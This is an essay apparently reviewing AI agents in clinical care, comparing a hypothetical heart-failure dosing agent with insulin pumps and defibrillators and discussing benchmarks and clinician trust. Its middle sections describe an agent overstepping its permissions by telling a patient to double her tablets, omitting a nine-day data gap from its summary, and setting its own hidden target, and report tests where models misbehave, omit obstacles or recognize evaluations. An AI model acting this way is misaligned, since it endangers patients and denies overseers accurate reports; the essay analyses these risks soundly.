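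*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of software that learns from data how to treat patients, describes other stand-ins of this kind. Rewarding a short hospital stay can encourage premature discharge, and rewarding adherence ignores whether the treatment helps. Some stand-in is usually unavoidable, because deaths are too rare to guide a weekly decision. A clinic can reduce the problem by using several measures that fail in different ways, such as prescribed dose, refills and symptoms.

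A sub-goal can also be based on the right measurements but leave out something the patient values. Beta-blockers can cause fatigue. The 70-year-old woman in the example might live on the third floor without an elevator and look after her husband. She might manage the stairs on a moderate dose but stop going out on the target dose. The cardiologist asked for the highest doses she tolerates, but the agent receives only blood pressure, pulse and laboratory values, so it judges what she tolerates by those alone. She might well choose the lower dose if somebody asked her.

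Adding her preference to a score may not protect it. If the agent loses 50 points for keeping her indoors and gains 60 for reaching the target, it will keep her indoors. Zhao argues that developers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, since optimization can override them for a larger gain. The same reasoning applies to a treatment the patient has refused.

### False beliefs, overstepping and omissions

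Sometimes the agent's aim is reasonable but it is wrong about the patient's situation. Suppose the heart-failure agent reads in an old discharge letter that the patient has stopped her potassium supplement, when she still takes it. Her potassium rises. The agent attributes this to spironolactone, proposes halving the dose, postpones the sacubitril/valsartan increase and orders more tests. Each step would make sense if she had stopped the supplement. New results don't correct the mistake, because every high potassium reading fits the agent's explanation.

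Kantor (2026) argues in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that the most important failures of agents are errors that compound across dependent decisions, and that the medical literature has neglected them in favor of diagnostic accuracy. The article is an opinion piece without data, but tests give it some support. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) found that the model Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a stomach-acid drug that the chart listed. They also found that when agents' written notes failed, the cause was usually an error earlier in the task.

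An agent may also exceed its permissions to finish its task. In week 11 the patient is one step short of her target, and the cardiologist who must sign dose changes is on leave. The agent can't prescribe, but it can message the patient, so it tells her to take two of the tablets she already has. It has changed her dose without authority, even though it used only tools the clinic gave it. Limits on the agent therefore have to cover what its messages can cause as well as which tools it may call.

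OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models for this general kind of misbehavior. In one staged test that tempts models to misbehave, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 55.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement was much smaller in more realistic work settings, about two- to threefold. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result warrants some caution, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two later models, reports that GPT-6 Astra already showed a good many signs of recognizing tests and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more.

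Finally, an agent can do acceptable work and still mislead people about it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure cuff sends no data for nine days, so the agent relies on a clinic reading from two weeks earlier and proposes a dose increase. Its summary gives the reading but doesn't mention the gap. A nurse who knew about the gap would phone the patient before acting on the proposal.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports more omissions of this kind in two newer models. In two tests, both models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. These tests were not clinical, and they give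 no rate that a heart-failure clinic could use. As evidence about agents in general, though, they give a hospital reason not to assume that a newer model will write more complete reports. Ordinary software could list missing readings and failed tool calls beside the agent's summary, so that the nurse would not depend on the agent to disclose them.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and uncorrected, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task without error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% per step, this falls to about 36%. To complete the task without error 95% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

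Checking each step can greatly improve these success rates. If a check finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). For example, if the check repairs 80% of errors, a step's chance of success rises from 99% to 99.8%, and twenty such steps all succeed 96% of the time.

But a check can also make correct steps wrong. If it does this to a share *f* of them, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − *pf*. With *f* at just 1%, the chance that all twenty steps succeed drops from 96% to 79%, which is lower than with no check.

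The size of *c* depends largely on where the check gets its information. A laboratory result can contradict what the agent expected, and Kantor notes that tools with deterministic or externally verifiable results can partly check a language model. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning may catch an arithmetic mistake, but it still relies on the discharge letter that was wrong about the supplement. If self-correction repairs only 20% of errors, the overall success rate rises from 82% to 85%.

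Real errors are rarely independent. If one patient in 100 has a badly muddled record, the agent might get all twenty steps wrong for her and every step right for everyone else. Steps would still be 99% reliable on average, and 99% of tasks would succeed. The clinic's figures would look excellent even though one patient received the wrong care at every step. Errors can also cluster across patients, because copies of an agent share one model and Kantor expects them to share its failures.

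The calculation also treats all errors alike, although a needless blood test does far less harm than a wrong dose. It is most useful as a warning against judging an agent that runs for 12 weeks by how well it does one step.

### How agents score in record systems

Researchers have tested agents on short and long tasks in record systems. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, summarizes results from MedAgentBench, in which agents look up information and place orders in a virtual record system. *ART* (2026) used the same framework to test agents on calculations and conditional rules. PhysicianBench has longer tasks, adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added scans and pathology slides in *HealthAgentBench*.

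| Test | Tasks | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, as summarized in *Medmarks* | 300 tasks, most with a single step | 4% to 70% in the first version; in the second, GPT-4.1 reached 91%, or 98% with added memory |
| *ART* | 200 each of retrieval, calculation over 24 hours, and threshold rules | Two older models scored 100% on retrieval, 28% and 64% on calculation, and 32% and 38% on threshold rules |
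| PhysicianBench | 100 tasks, averaging 27 tool calls | Best model: 46% on one attempt, 28% on all three attempts |
| HealthAgentBench | 75 tasks in nine categories, using real patient data | 32% to 57% across six agents |

The threshold tasks in ART resemble the heart-failure agent's daily work, such as raising a dose only if potassium is below 5.5. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved every value correctly but failed most of the tasks that required applying a rule to a value. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

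PhysicianBench is closer to what a clinic would want to know. Agents worked with de-identified Stanford records, and the test checked whether the orders they placed appeared in the record system. It had 670 checkpoints, about seven per task, and an agent completed a task only if it passed every checkpoint in that task. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed about 46% of tasks. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would get about the same result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and newer models probably do better.

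GPT-5.5's failures cluster strongly on certain tasks. If it had the same 46% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all three attempts for about 10% of tasks, but it did so for 28%. The model evidently handles some kinds of case dependably and others badly, so a clinic would gain more from learning which kinds it handles well than from knowing its average success rate.

The two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they reached roughly the right plan but left out a dose, a monitoring step or a safety warning. When an agent failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order. In the heart-failure clinic, an agent might write "repeat potassium in one week" without ordering the test, and a clinician who read only the note would assume the test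 had been ordered.

In HealthAgentBench, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.7% each. Some of the low scores reflect strict marking, since each task bundles several questions and requires every answer to be right. But one of the harder categories asked agents to find errors that the researchers planted in hospital records, including physically impossible values. An agent that misses such errors may build its plan on them.

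None of these scores shows whether an agent searched thoroughly enough before concluding that something was absent. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 15,280 tasks on 191 synthetic patients. To pass, an agent must give the right answer, cite exactly the right records and, where the task requires it, show that its search was complete. The heart-failure agent likewise needs to show that its search was complete when it concludes that there has been no potassium result since the patient started spironolactone.

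### The AI Clinician

These tests don't show whether a course of treatment helps a patient, because the patient's potassium level in them doesn't change in response to the agent's orders. Earlier research examined that question using real patients' records. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. It learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

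The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, the software could choose among 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came only at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The software then derived a policy, a rule giving the best treatment for each condition a patient might be in. The researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy recommended.

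Survival is a much better reward than length of stay, so the critics concentrated on the evaluation. Nobody had treated a patient with the policy, and its estimated benefit came from old records. According to Zhao, the main difficulty is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. A doctor may give more vasopressor because a patient looks gray and confused. If the patient dies, software with no data on how she looked may attribute her death to the drug.

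The number of informative patients can also be tiny. To estimate how a new policy would have done, researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors treated them as the policy would have. If doctors and the policy agree on 40% of blocks, and each block is independent, they agree on ten blocks in a row for about one in 10,000 patients. A database of 17,000 patients would then contain about two complete matches. Those patients may also be unusual, for instance because they needed little treatment.

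Omer Gottesman and colleagues, in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), told readers of such studies to check whether the software had the information the doctors had used to make their decisions, how many patients the estimate was actually based on, and whether the policy would behave sensibly in practice. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician by examining the treatments it proposed for individual patients. In 2024, *Reinforcement learning in dynamic treatment regimes needs critical reexamination* reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The policies' rankings changed with the reward and the evaluation method, and in some cases a policy that chose at random scored higher than the learned ones.

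Later work has not removed these doubts. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey, describes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49% received no treatment. This gives a policy trained in intensive care little information to use. *TECM* (2025) states that all its learned strategies for giving heparin, a blood thinner, reduced deaths and hospital stays, but this too is an estimate from existing databases. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) again uses 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor and scores policies partly by how often they agree with clinicians. This measure is limited because a policy must sometimes disagree with clinicians to add anything, yet the data provide little support for a policy that often does.

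Other researchers are changing the objective or the source of the proposals. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives its objective from clinicians' notes, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies language models to the same problem. Both approaches may produce better policies, but past records alone aren't enough to establish that patients would do better. Zhao concludes that the field has produced many policies and little evidence from their use in care. Studies based on past records are still useful for discarding weak policies before anyone tries them on a patient.

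### Judging an agent by data it has changed

An agent's own choices shape the data collected while it is in use. Suppose 100 patients in the heart-failure clinic have a potassium level between 5.0 and 5.5, and raising their doses would push three of them to a dangerous level. The agent delays the increase in all 100 cases. The record then shows 100 cautious decisions and no emergencies, as it would if the increases would have been safe for everyone. Nobody can tell from the record whether the agent prevented three emergencies or needlessly withheld useful treatment from 100 people.

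If the developer then trains a new version on this record, the training data will contain many examples in which waiting went well and none in which anyone tried the alternative, so the caution can become self-confirming. Zhao describes a similar loop in the allocation of care, where giving a group fewer resources reduces the benefit that staff observe, which seems to justify giving the group even less.

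The agent also influences which measurements are taken. If it orders more potassium tests for patients it has classed as risky, it will find more high results among them, partly because it tested them more often. A patient it considers stable may also have high potassium that goes undetected for lack of a test. The agent's accuracy may change after launch too, because a policy that departs from past practice leads patients into situations that were rare in the old data.

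One remedy is to randomize the agent's choice when clinicians consider two options equally acceptable. For example, the clinic could randomly schedule a stable patient's next blood test for one week or two weeks later, and record the probability of each option. Researchers already use this kind of repeated randomization to study phone-based health coaching, in micro-randomized trials. Zhao notes that such rapid experiments may not be possible for high-risk treatments, and that conventional randomized trials remain important where the stakes demand them. To evaluate dose increases at a potassium of 5.3, the clinic would need to compare patients under the agent with similar patients under ordinary care. It should also count deaths and hospital admissions, which the agent can't improve simply by ordering fewer tests.

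## What have devices that adjust treatment by themselves shown about trust?

Some medical devices already change a patient's treatment without a person approving each change, and researchers have compared them with ordinary care in randomized trials. Automated insulin delivery systems adjust a dose every few minutes, day and night. Implantable defibrillators shock a heart that has entered a deadly rhythm. In *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, the cardiologist Modi (2026) argues that the defibrillator shows how to bring AI agents into clinics. According to Modi, clinicians accepted the device because it acted within limits they could program, override and audit, and they never needed it to be infallible.

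Modi's article is a commentary and has no data on why clinicians trusted the device. The trials of both kinds of device give a better idea of what people were trusting and how much an agent resembles it.

### How automated insulin delivery works

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients must take it. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycemia, or low glucose, which can leave a person confused or unconscious. An automated system uses a control algorithm to adjust an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin.

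The sensor sends a reading every few minutes, and the algorithm uses it to forecast glucose levels. Most systems forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes one common method, model predictive control, which accounts for insulin already given, its slow absorption and the time of day. The pump then delivers slightly more or less background insulin (the basal rate), or adds a small correction dose.

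Suppose a glucose reading at 2 a.m. is 112 mg/dL and falling by 2 every minute. At that rate it would be 52 half an hour later, well below 70, the bottom of the usual target range. The pump stops delivering insulin until the forecast recovers. Insulin already under the skin can't be taken back and keeps working for hours, so the forecast has to give enough warning.

When the glucose sensor fails, the algorithm has no readings to forecast from, and treatment continues with less automation. A hybrid pump, the common type that still needs the user to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, returns to the basal rates a clinician programmed, and the user tests a drop of blood and decides on any correction. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck, Damiano and colleagues, 2022) tested a more autonomous device, the iLet. Without its sensor, the iLet follows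 a basal schedule that its own algorithm worked out earlier, and it corrects high glucose only when the user enters a blood test result.

Systems differ in which of the remaining settings people control and which the software controls. The table compares the iLet with two hybrid systems, using details from *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* and *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

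| System | What people set | What the algorithm works out |
|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | A glucose target between about 80 and 200 mg/dL, the carbohydrate in each meal, and temporary modes for more or less insulin | The insulin rate, and how long insulin stays active in this user |
| MiniMed 780G | The carbohydrate in each meal, and a temporary target of 150 mg/dL for extra caution | The basal rate, and the user's sensitivity to insulin, which it updates once a day |
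| iLet | Body weight, a target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller | Every dose, including meal doses, and the backup schedule |

None of these algorithms chooses its own glucose target. They adapt the amount of insulin needed to reach a target that a person picked.

Some settings give less control than they appear to. A CamAPS FX user can set the "active insulin time" to anything from 2 to 8 hours, but this has no effect on automatic dosing because the algorithm learns its own value. Other displays are more useful. One young person interviewed for *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes* checked a diamond on the Control-IQ pump, another hybrid system, before having a snack. The diamond turns orange when the pump is reducing insulin and red when the pump has stopped it.

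### What the insulin trials found

The usual measure of success is the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. A 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues, summarized in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, tested it in very young children. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) studied adults with type 2, the more common form of diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.

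| Trial | Participants and length | Time in range, automated delivery | Time in range, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 people aged 14 to 71, type 1; 6 months | 61% to 71% | 59%, unchanged |
| Russell and colleagues | 326 people aged 6 to 79, type 1; 13 weeks | 51% to 65% | 51% to 54% |
| Wadwa and colleagues | 102 children aged 2 to 5, type 1; 13 weeks | 57% to 69% | 55% to 56% |
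| Kudva and colleagues | 319 adults, type 2; 13 weeks | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% |

People using the devices consistently spent more time in the target glucose range than the comparison groups, by 11 to 14 percentage points, or roughly three hours a day. All the comparison groups also had continuous glucose sensors, so better information alone doesn't explain the difference. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of Control-IQ and found a gain of about 12 points.

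The iLet trial is the most relevant to agents, because its users could not change any insulin dose the device chose. Ten of the 219 people using it had severe hypoglycemia, as did two of the 107 in the comparison group. The rates were 17.7 and 10.8 episodes per 100 person-years, but there were too few episodes to show whether the device raised the risk. The iLet group also reported 214 episodes of high glucose. The trial's medical monitor attributed nearly all of them to failures of the tube set that carries insulin into the body. The comparison group reported two episodes, but the protocol required reports of tube failures only from iLet users. Two children needed a separate long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even at the algorithm's maximum dose. A dose limit that protects most patients can leave a few undertreated, and a clinician has to notice them.

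Most people who start using these systems in trials keep using them. About 9% of the iLet group stopped before the 13 weeks ended. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) found that 9,451 users in routine care left automation on for a median of 94% of the time. But the analysis included only people with more than 12 months of data after starting, so it left out anyone who quit within the first year. The 94% also measures how much people relied on the device, not how much they trusted it or how often its alarms woke them. Some systems let users adjust the alarm thresholds, which may make the device easier to live with but could also delay a warning.

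*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports that severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis were less common over a year of Control-IQ use than in historical data. Sensors and training have also improved, so the pump may not account for the whole difference. Switching from automatic to manual control carries its own risk. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 people on dialysis in which the only episode of severe hypoglycemia during the automated period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

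When people can easily refuse software's advice, they rely less on adaptive software than on fixed software. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers a crossover trial in which participants accepted 79% of meal doses from an adaptive calculator and 94% from a fixed one. The adaptive calculator didn't improve their glucose control. The analysis included 33 people, too few to tell whether participants were right to doubt the calculator or whether their doubts kept it from working.

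### A shock without permission

The 70-year-old woman in the heart-failure example might well have an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a small generator that monitors the heartbeat through a wire. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient passes out within seconds, too soon for anyone to approve a shock. The clinician therefore programs the device beforehand, setting how fast a rhythm must be and how long it must last before the device treats it.

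*Intermuscular two-incision technique for implantation of the subcutaneous implantable cardioverter defibrillator* describes a typical two-zone setup. In one zone, the device decides whether to shock based on heart rate alone. In the other, it also analyzes the shape of the electrical signal, because a harmless fast rhythm can reach the same rate as a deadly one. Clinicians chose the rate cutoffs for each patient.

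The device still gives inappropriate shocks fairly often. In the PRAETORIAN trial, about 10% of patients had one within a year and about 15% within five years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. The usual cause is a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, that the device misclassifies as a dangerous one. A damaged wire can also produce electrical noise that looks like fibrillation. *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias*, a European consensus statement, includes a recording in which a shock triggered by such noise started real fibrillation.

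Patients find shocks very distressing, and in an earlier trial, MADIT II, those who had an inappropriate shock were about twice as likely to die. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* points out that this may be partly because sicker patients have more atrial fibrillation.

Many of these shocks came from devices working as clinicians had programmed them. Clinicians used to choose low rate thresholds and short detection times because they believed that fast treatment prevented sudden death. The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups with different device settings. In one group, devices treated only rates of at least 200 beats per minute, after 2.5 seconds. In another, they waited 60 seconds at rates between 170 and 199, and 12 seconds at rates between 200 and 249, as *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator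 Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes. The third group had conventional settings.

Across trials of this kind, higher thresholds and longer waits significantly reduced inappropriate treatment, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. Patients with higher thresholds did not faint significantly more often, and they had a lower risk of death. Experienced clinicians had set limits that seemed cautious but harmed patients, and it took randomized trials to show the harm. The heart-failure clinic's limits of 5.5 for potassium and 100 for blood pressure may also seem reasonable but be wrong.

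More information also helps devices avoid inappropriate shocks. In the OPTION trial, every patient had a device that could sense both the upper and lower chambers of the heart, but researchers randomly assigned some devices to use only the lower-chamber signal. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* reports that, at heart rates of 170 or more, 7.6% of patients whose devices used only that signal had an inappropriate shock, compared with 3.9% of patients whose devices used both.

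Clinicians can find these errors because the ICD stores a recording of what it sensed before each shock. They typically read the device's memory every three to six months, and remote monitoring sends data to the clinic between visits. This review can't stop a wrong shock, but it lets the clinic reprogram the device before the next one. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, 22% of the children had inappropriate shocks, and the number fell quickly after clinicians raised the thresholds and lengthened the detection times. In an emergency, staff can pause treatment on many models by placing a magnet over the device.

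The log doesn't always show whether a shock was necessary, though. Clinicians class a shock as appropriate if the device delivered it in response to a ventricular rhythm that met the programmed criteria, but many such rhythms stop without treatment.

### From a pump to a conversation

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested software that got its data by talking to patients, rather than by reading a signal from the body as insulin pumps and ICDs do. The study randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford primary care clinics to the voice agent or to usual care for eight weeks. In the voice group, each patient's clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for morning glucose and the rules for changing the dose. Patients then spoke to an Amazon smart speaker for about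 two minutes a day to report their glucose and insulin use and hear their next dose.

| Outcome | Voice agent (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose target by week 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Average dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin doses taken, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycemia | 11 | 10 |

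Neither group had severe hypoglycemia, and the voice agent responded to the 11 mild episodes in its group by lowering the dose. But the trial was very small and relied mostly on what patients reported. Glucose also got worse in the usual-care group, which makes the difference between the groups look larger.

The table also shows that the voice agent changed doses more than four times as often, which may be why it did better. A nurse who phoned every day and followed the same rules might have done equally well. The trial therefore supports frequent adjustment under a protocol but provides little evidence about machine judgment, because the software made no medical judgments. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the software to let the AI decide doses independently. Clinicians stepped in for four of the 16 patients, mostly to change a target range or a maximum dose.

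Vakili and Nayak later founded UpDoc, which sells a product that divides the work the same way. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a large language model now handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the FDA posted the clearance in December 2025 and the company announced it in June 2026. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment rules. On Liu and Liu's scale this is A3, bounded delegated action, although the patient still injects the insulin.

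The FDA did not base its clearance of UpDoc's product on a new trial. The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." UpDoc qualified by showing that its product was similar enough to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system, and by submitting software documentation and usability studies. The FDA also approved in advance a list of changes the company may make, including new default glucose targets, higher maximum doses and new definitions of symptoms. Every change must keep the dose calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

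A fixed calculation doesn't protect against a wrong input. Patients can report their glucose by voice or text, and if the language model records 115 as 150, the algorithm will compute a dose for 150. A reading sent directly from a glucose meter avoids this error.

By mid-2026, Stanford, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health were deploying UpDoc's product. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Vakili, the company's chief executive, says physicians authorize the agent's limits beforehand and still double-check the system. His examples of what clinical AI can do, starting and stopping drugs and arranging follow-up tests, go beyond the insulin instructions in the FDA's summary. UpDoc also has an ADVOCATE award of up to $9.2 million to build a heart-failure agent (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE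 Autonomous Clinical AI*).

### How far the comparison holds

Modi is right that clinicians can accept a device that acts alone and sometimes makes mistakes. Several practices used with these devices would also suit the heart-failure agent. The clinic could test the agent's limits in trials, as ICD researchers did, instead of assuming that the cautious limit is the safe one. It could also plan for missing data, so that if a blood pressure cuff stops sending readings, the agent switches to a simpler form of care that somebody has already approved. The agent could show its current aim as plainly as the orange diamond does, and store the data behind each decision, as an ICD stores the heartbeat before a shock.

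The comparison with insulin systems is weaker on feedback, because the heart-failure agent gets much less of it. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces about 24,000 readings in 12 weeks, while the heart-failure patient might have eight potassium results in that time. If a pump gives slightly too much insulin, glucose starts to drop and the algorithm cuts back, usually within a couple of hours. An agent that keeps a patient on half doses gets no comparable signal, since the harm is a higher chance of a hospital admission or death months later. Insulin systems can be quite inaccurate at any one moment and still do well over a day because they keep correcting themselves, but the agent has to be right more often with much less data.

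The heart-failure agent also has a wider range of possible actions than an insulin pump. A pump can give more insulin, less or none, and engineers can test it over thousands of simulated days. The agent can search notes, order tests, message the patient, alert a nurse, prepare a prescription or wait, in any order. No test could cover every sequence, and the agent may choose a different one in the same situation, just as Sentinel sometimes gave the same reading a different rating.

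The most important difference between the iLet and the heart-failure agent is who chooses the target. An iLet set to a glucose target of 120 mg/dL keeps that target, whereas the agent set its own potassium target of 5.0. None of Modi's safeguards (programmed limits, an override and an audit) would have revealed the agent's target.

Part of the agent's job resembles UpDoc's. Raising sacubitril/valsartan by one step when blood pressure, potassium and kidney function are all within set limits is a fixed rule applied to measured values, and the insulin trials are a good reason to test it in heart failure. Insulin pumps do nothing comparable to working out why a patient is dizzy or whether she can tolerate a higher dose. One product could easily combine both kinds of task, and patients would hear the same voice for each. But a clinic that has watched an agent adjust insulin well for a year has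 learned little about whether the agent should start a new heart drug.

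## How much should a clinician trust an agent, and how can that be measured?

Trust is a person's belief that an agent will do a given task well when the person can't fully check its work. Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or overrides that work. A nurse can distrust an agent and still follow it, though people often treat trust and reliance as the same thing.

Engineers faced this problem in ships, aircraft and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers call the first error misuse (relying on automation that isn't up to the job) and the second disuse (rejecting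 automation that works well enough). In the heart-failure clinic, a cardiologist who signs a bad dose increase without reading it is misusing the agent, while a nurse who recalculates every dose the agent reliably gets right is close to disuse.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They group the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

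The cardiologist might know that the agent made no serious error in its last 250 dose increases (performance), that it checks potassium, blood pressure and kidney function before each increase (process), and that the developer built it for adults with a weak heartbeat who are not on dialysis (purpose). If a patient on dialysis joins the clinic, the agent's good record is little evidence that it will dose that patient safely, because it wasn't built for patients on dialysis.

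People also infer one basis for trust from another. After seeing a run of sensible doses, the cardiologist may assume the agent reasons as she would. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile, while trust based on several can be quite stable. A clinician who knows only the agent's record cannot judge whether its first bad failure was a fluke.

The idea of purpose is harder to apply to an agent that sets its own sub-goals. Lee and See reason that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. That reasoning fits an autopilot, which holds the altitude a pilot selects. But the cardiologist could have known what the heart-failure agent's designers intended and still not known about the agent's own potassium limit of 5.0.

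Reputation also affects trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. An enthusiastic colleague or an FDA clearance for a different product from the same company could do the same for a clinical agent.

### Matching trust to the task

Calibrated trust matches the agent's actual reliability. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how far it changes when reliability changes, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. If the heart-failure agent is right in 99% of routine dose increases, 90% of decisions to wait and 70% of its explanations for a patient's dizziness, calibrated trust would differ across the three tasks.

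| Property | What good trust does | How a nurse could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Matches the agent's reliability | She expects 95% of its explanations for dizziness to be right |
| Resolution | Changes about as much as reliability does | She puts dose increases at 92% and explanations for dizziness at 88% |
| Functional specificity | Attaches to one task at a time | She believes its explanation for dizziness because it handles dose increases well |
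| Temporal specificity | Follows changes in the agent's situation | She trusts today's proposal as usual, although the blood pressure cuff has sent nothing for nine days |

An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences between tasks. If 80% of the agent's work is routine dose increases and the other two tasks make up 10% each, it is right about 95% of the time. A nurse who expects it to be right 95% of the time on every task is perfectly calibrated on average, but she trusts it far too much about dizziness, where it is wrong in three cases out of ten.

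Hiring skeptical staff might not help catch more of an agent's errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

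### What clinicians say and what they do

The simplest way to measure clinicians' trust is to ask them about it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, conducted between February and April 2025. Most worked in intensive care or emergency medicine. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

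The researchers conclude that these clinicians' trust depends on transparency. That probably describes what clinicians want, but an output can be understandable and still wrong. A good explanation should lower trust when it reveals bad reasoning, and the survey didn't ask about that. One emergency physician came closer to this idea in an interview, describing the right attitude as "trust, but verify" and refusing to trust output that made no logical sense.

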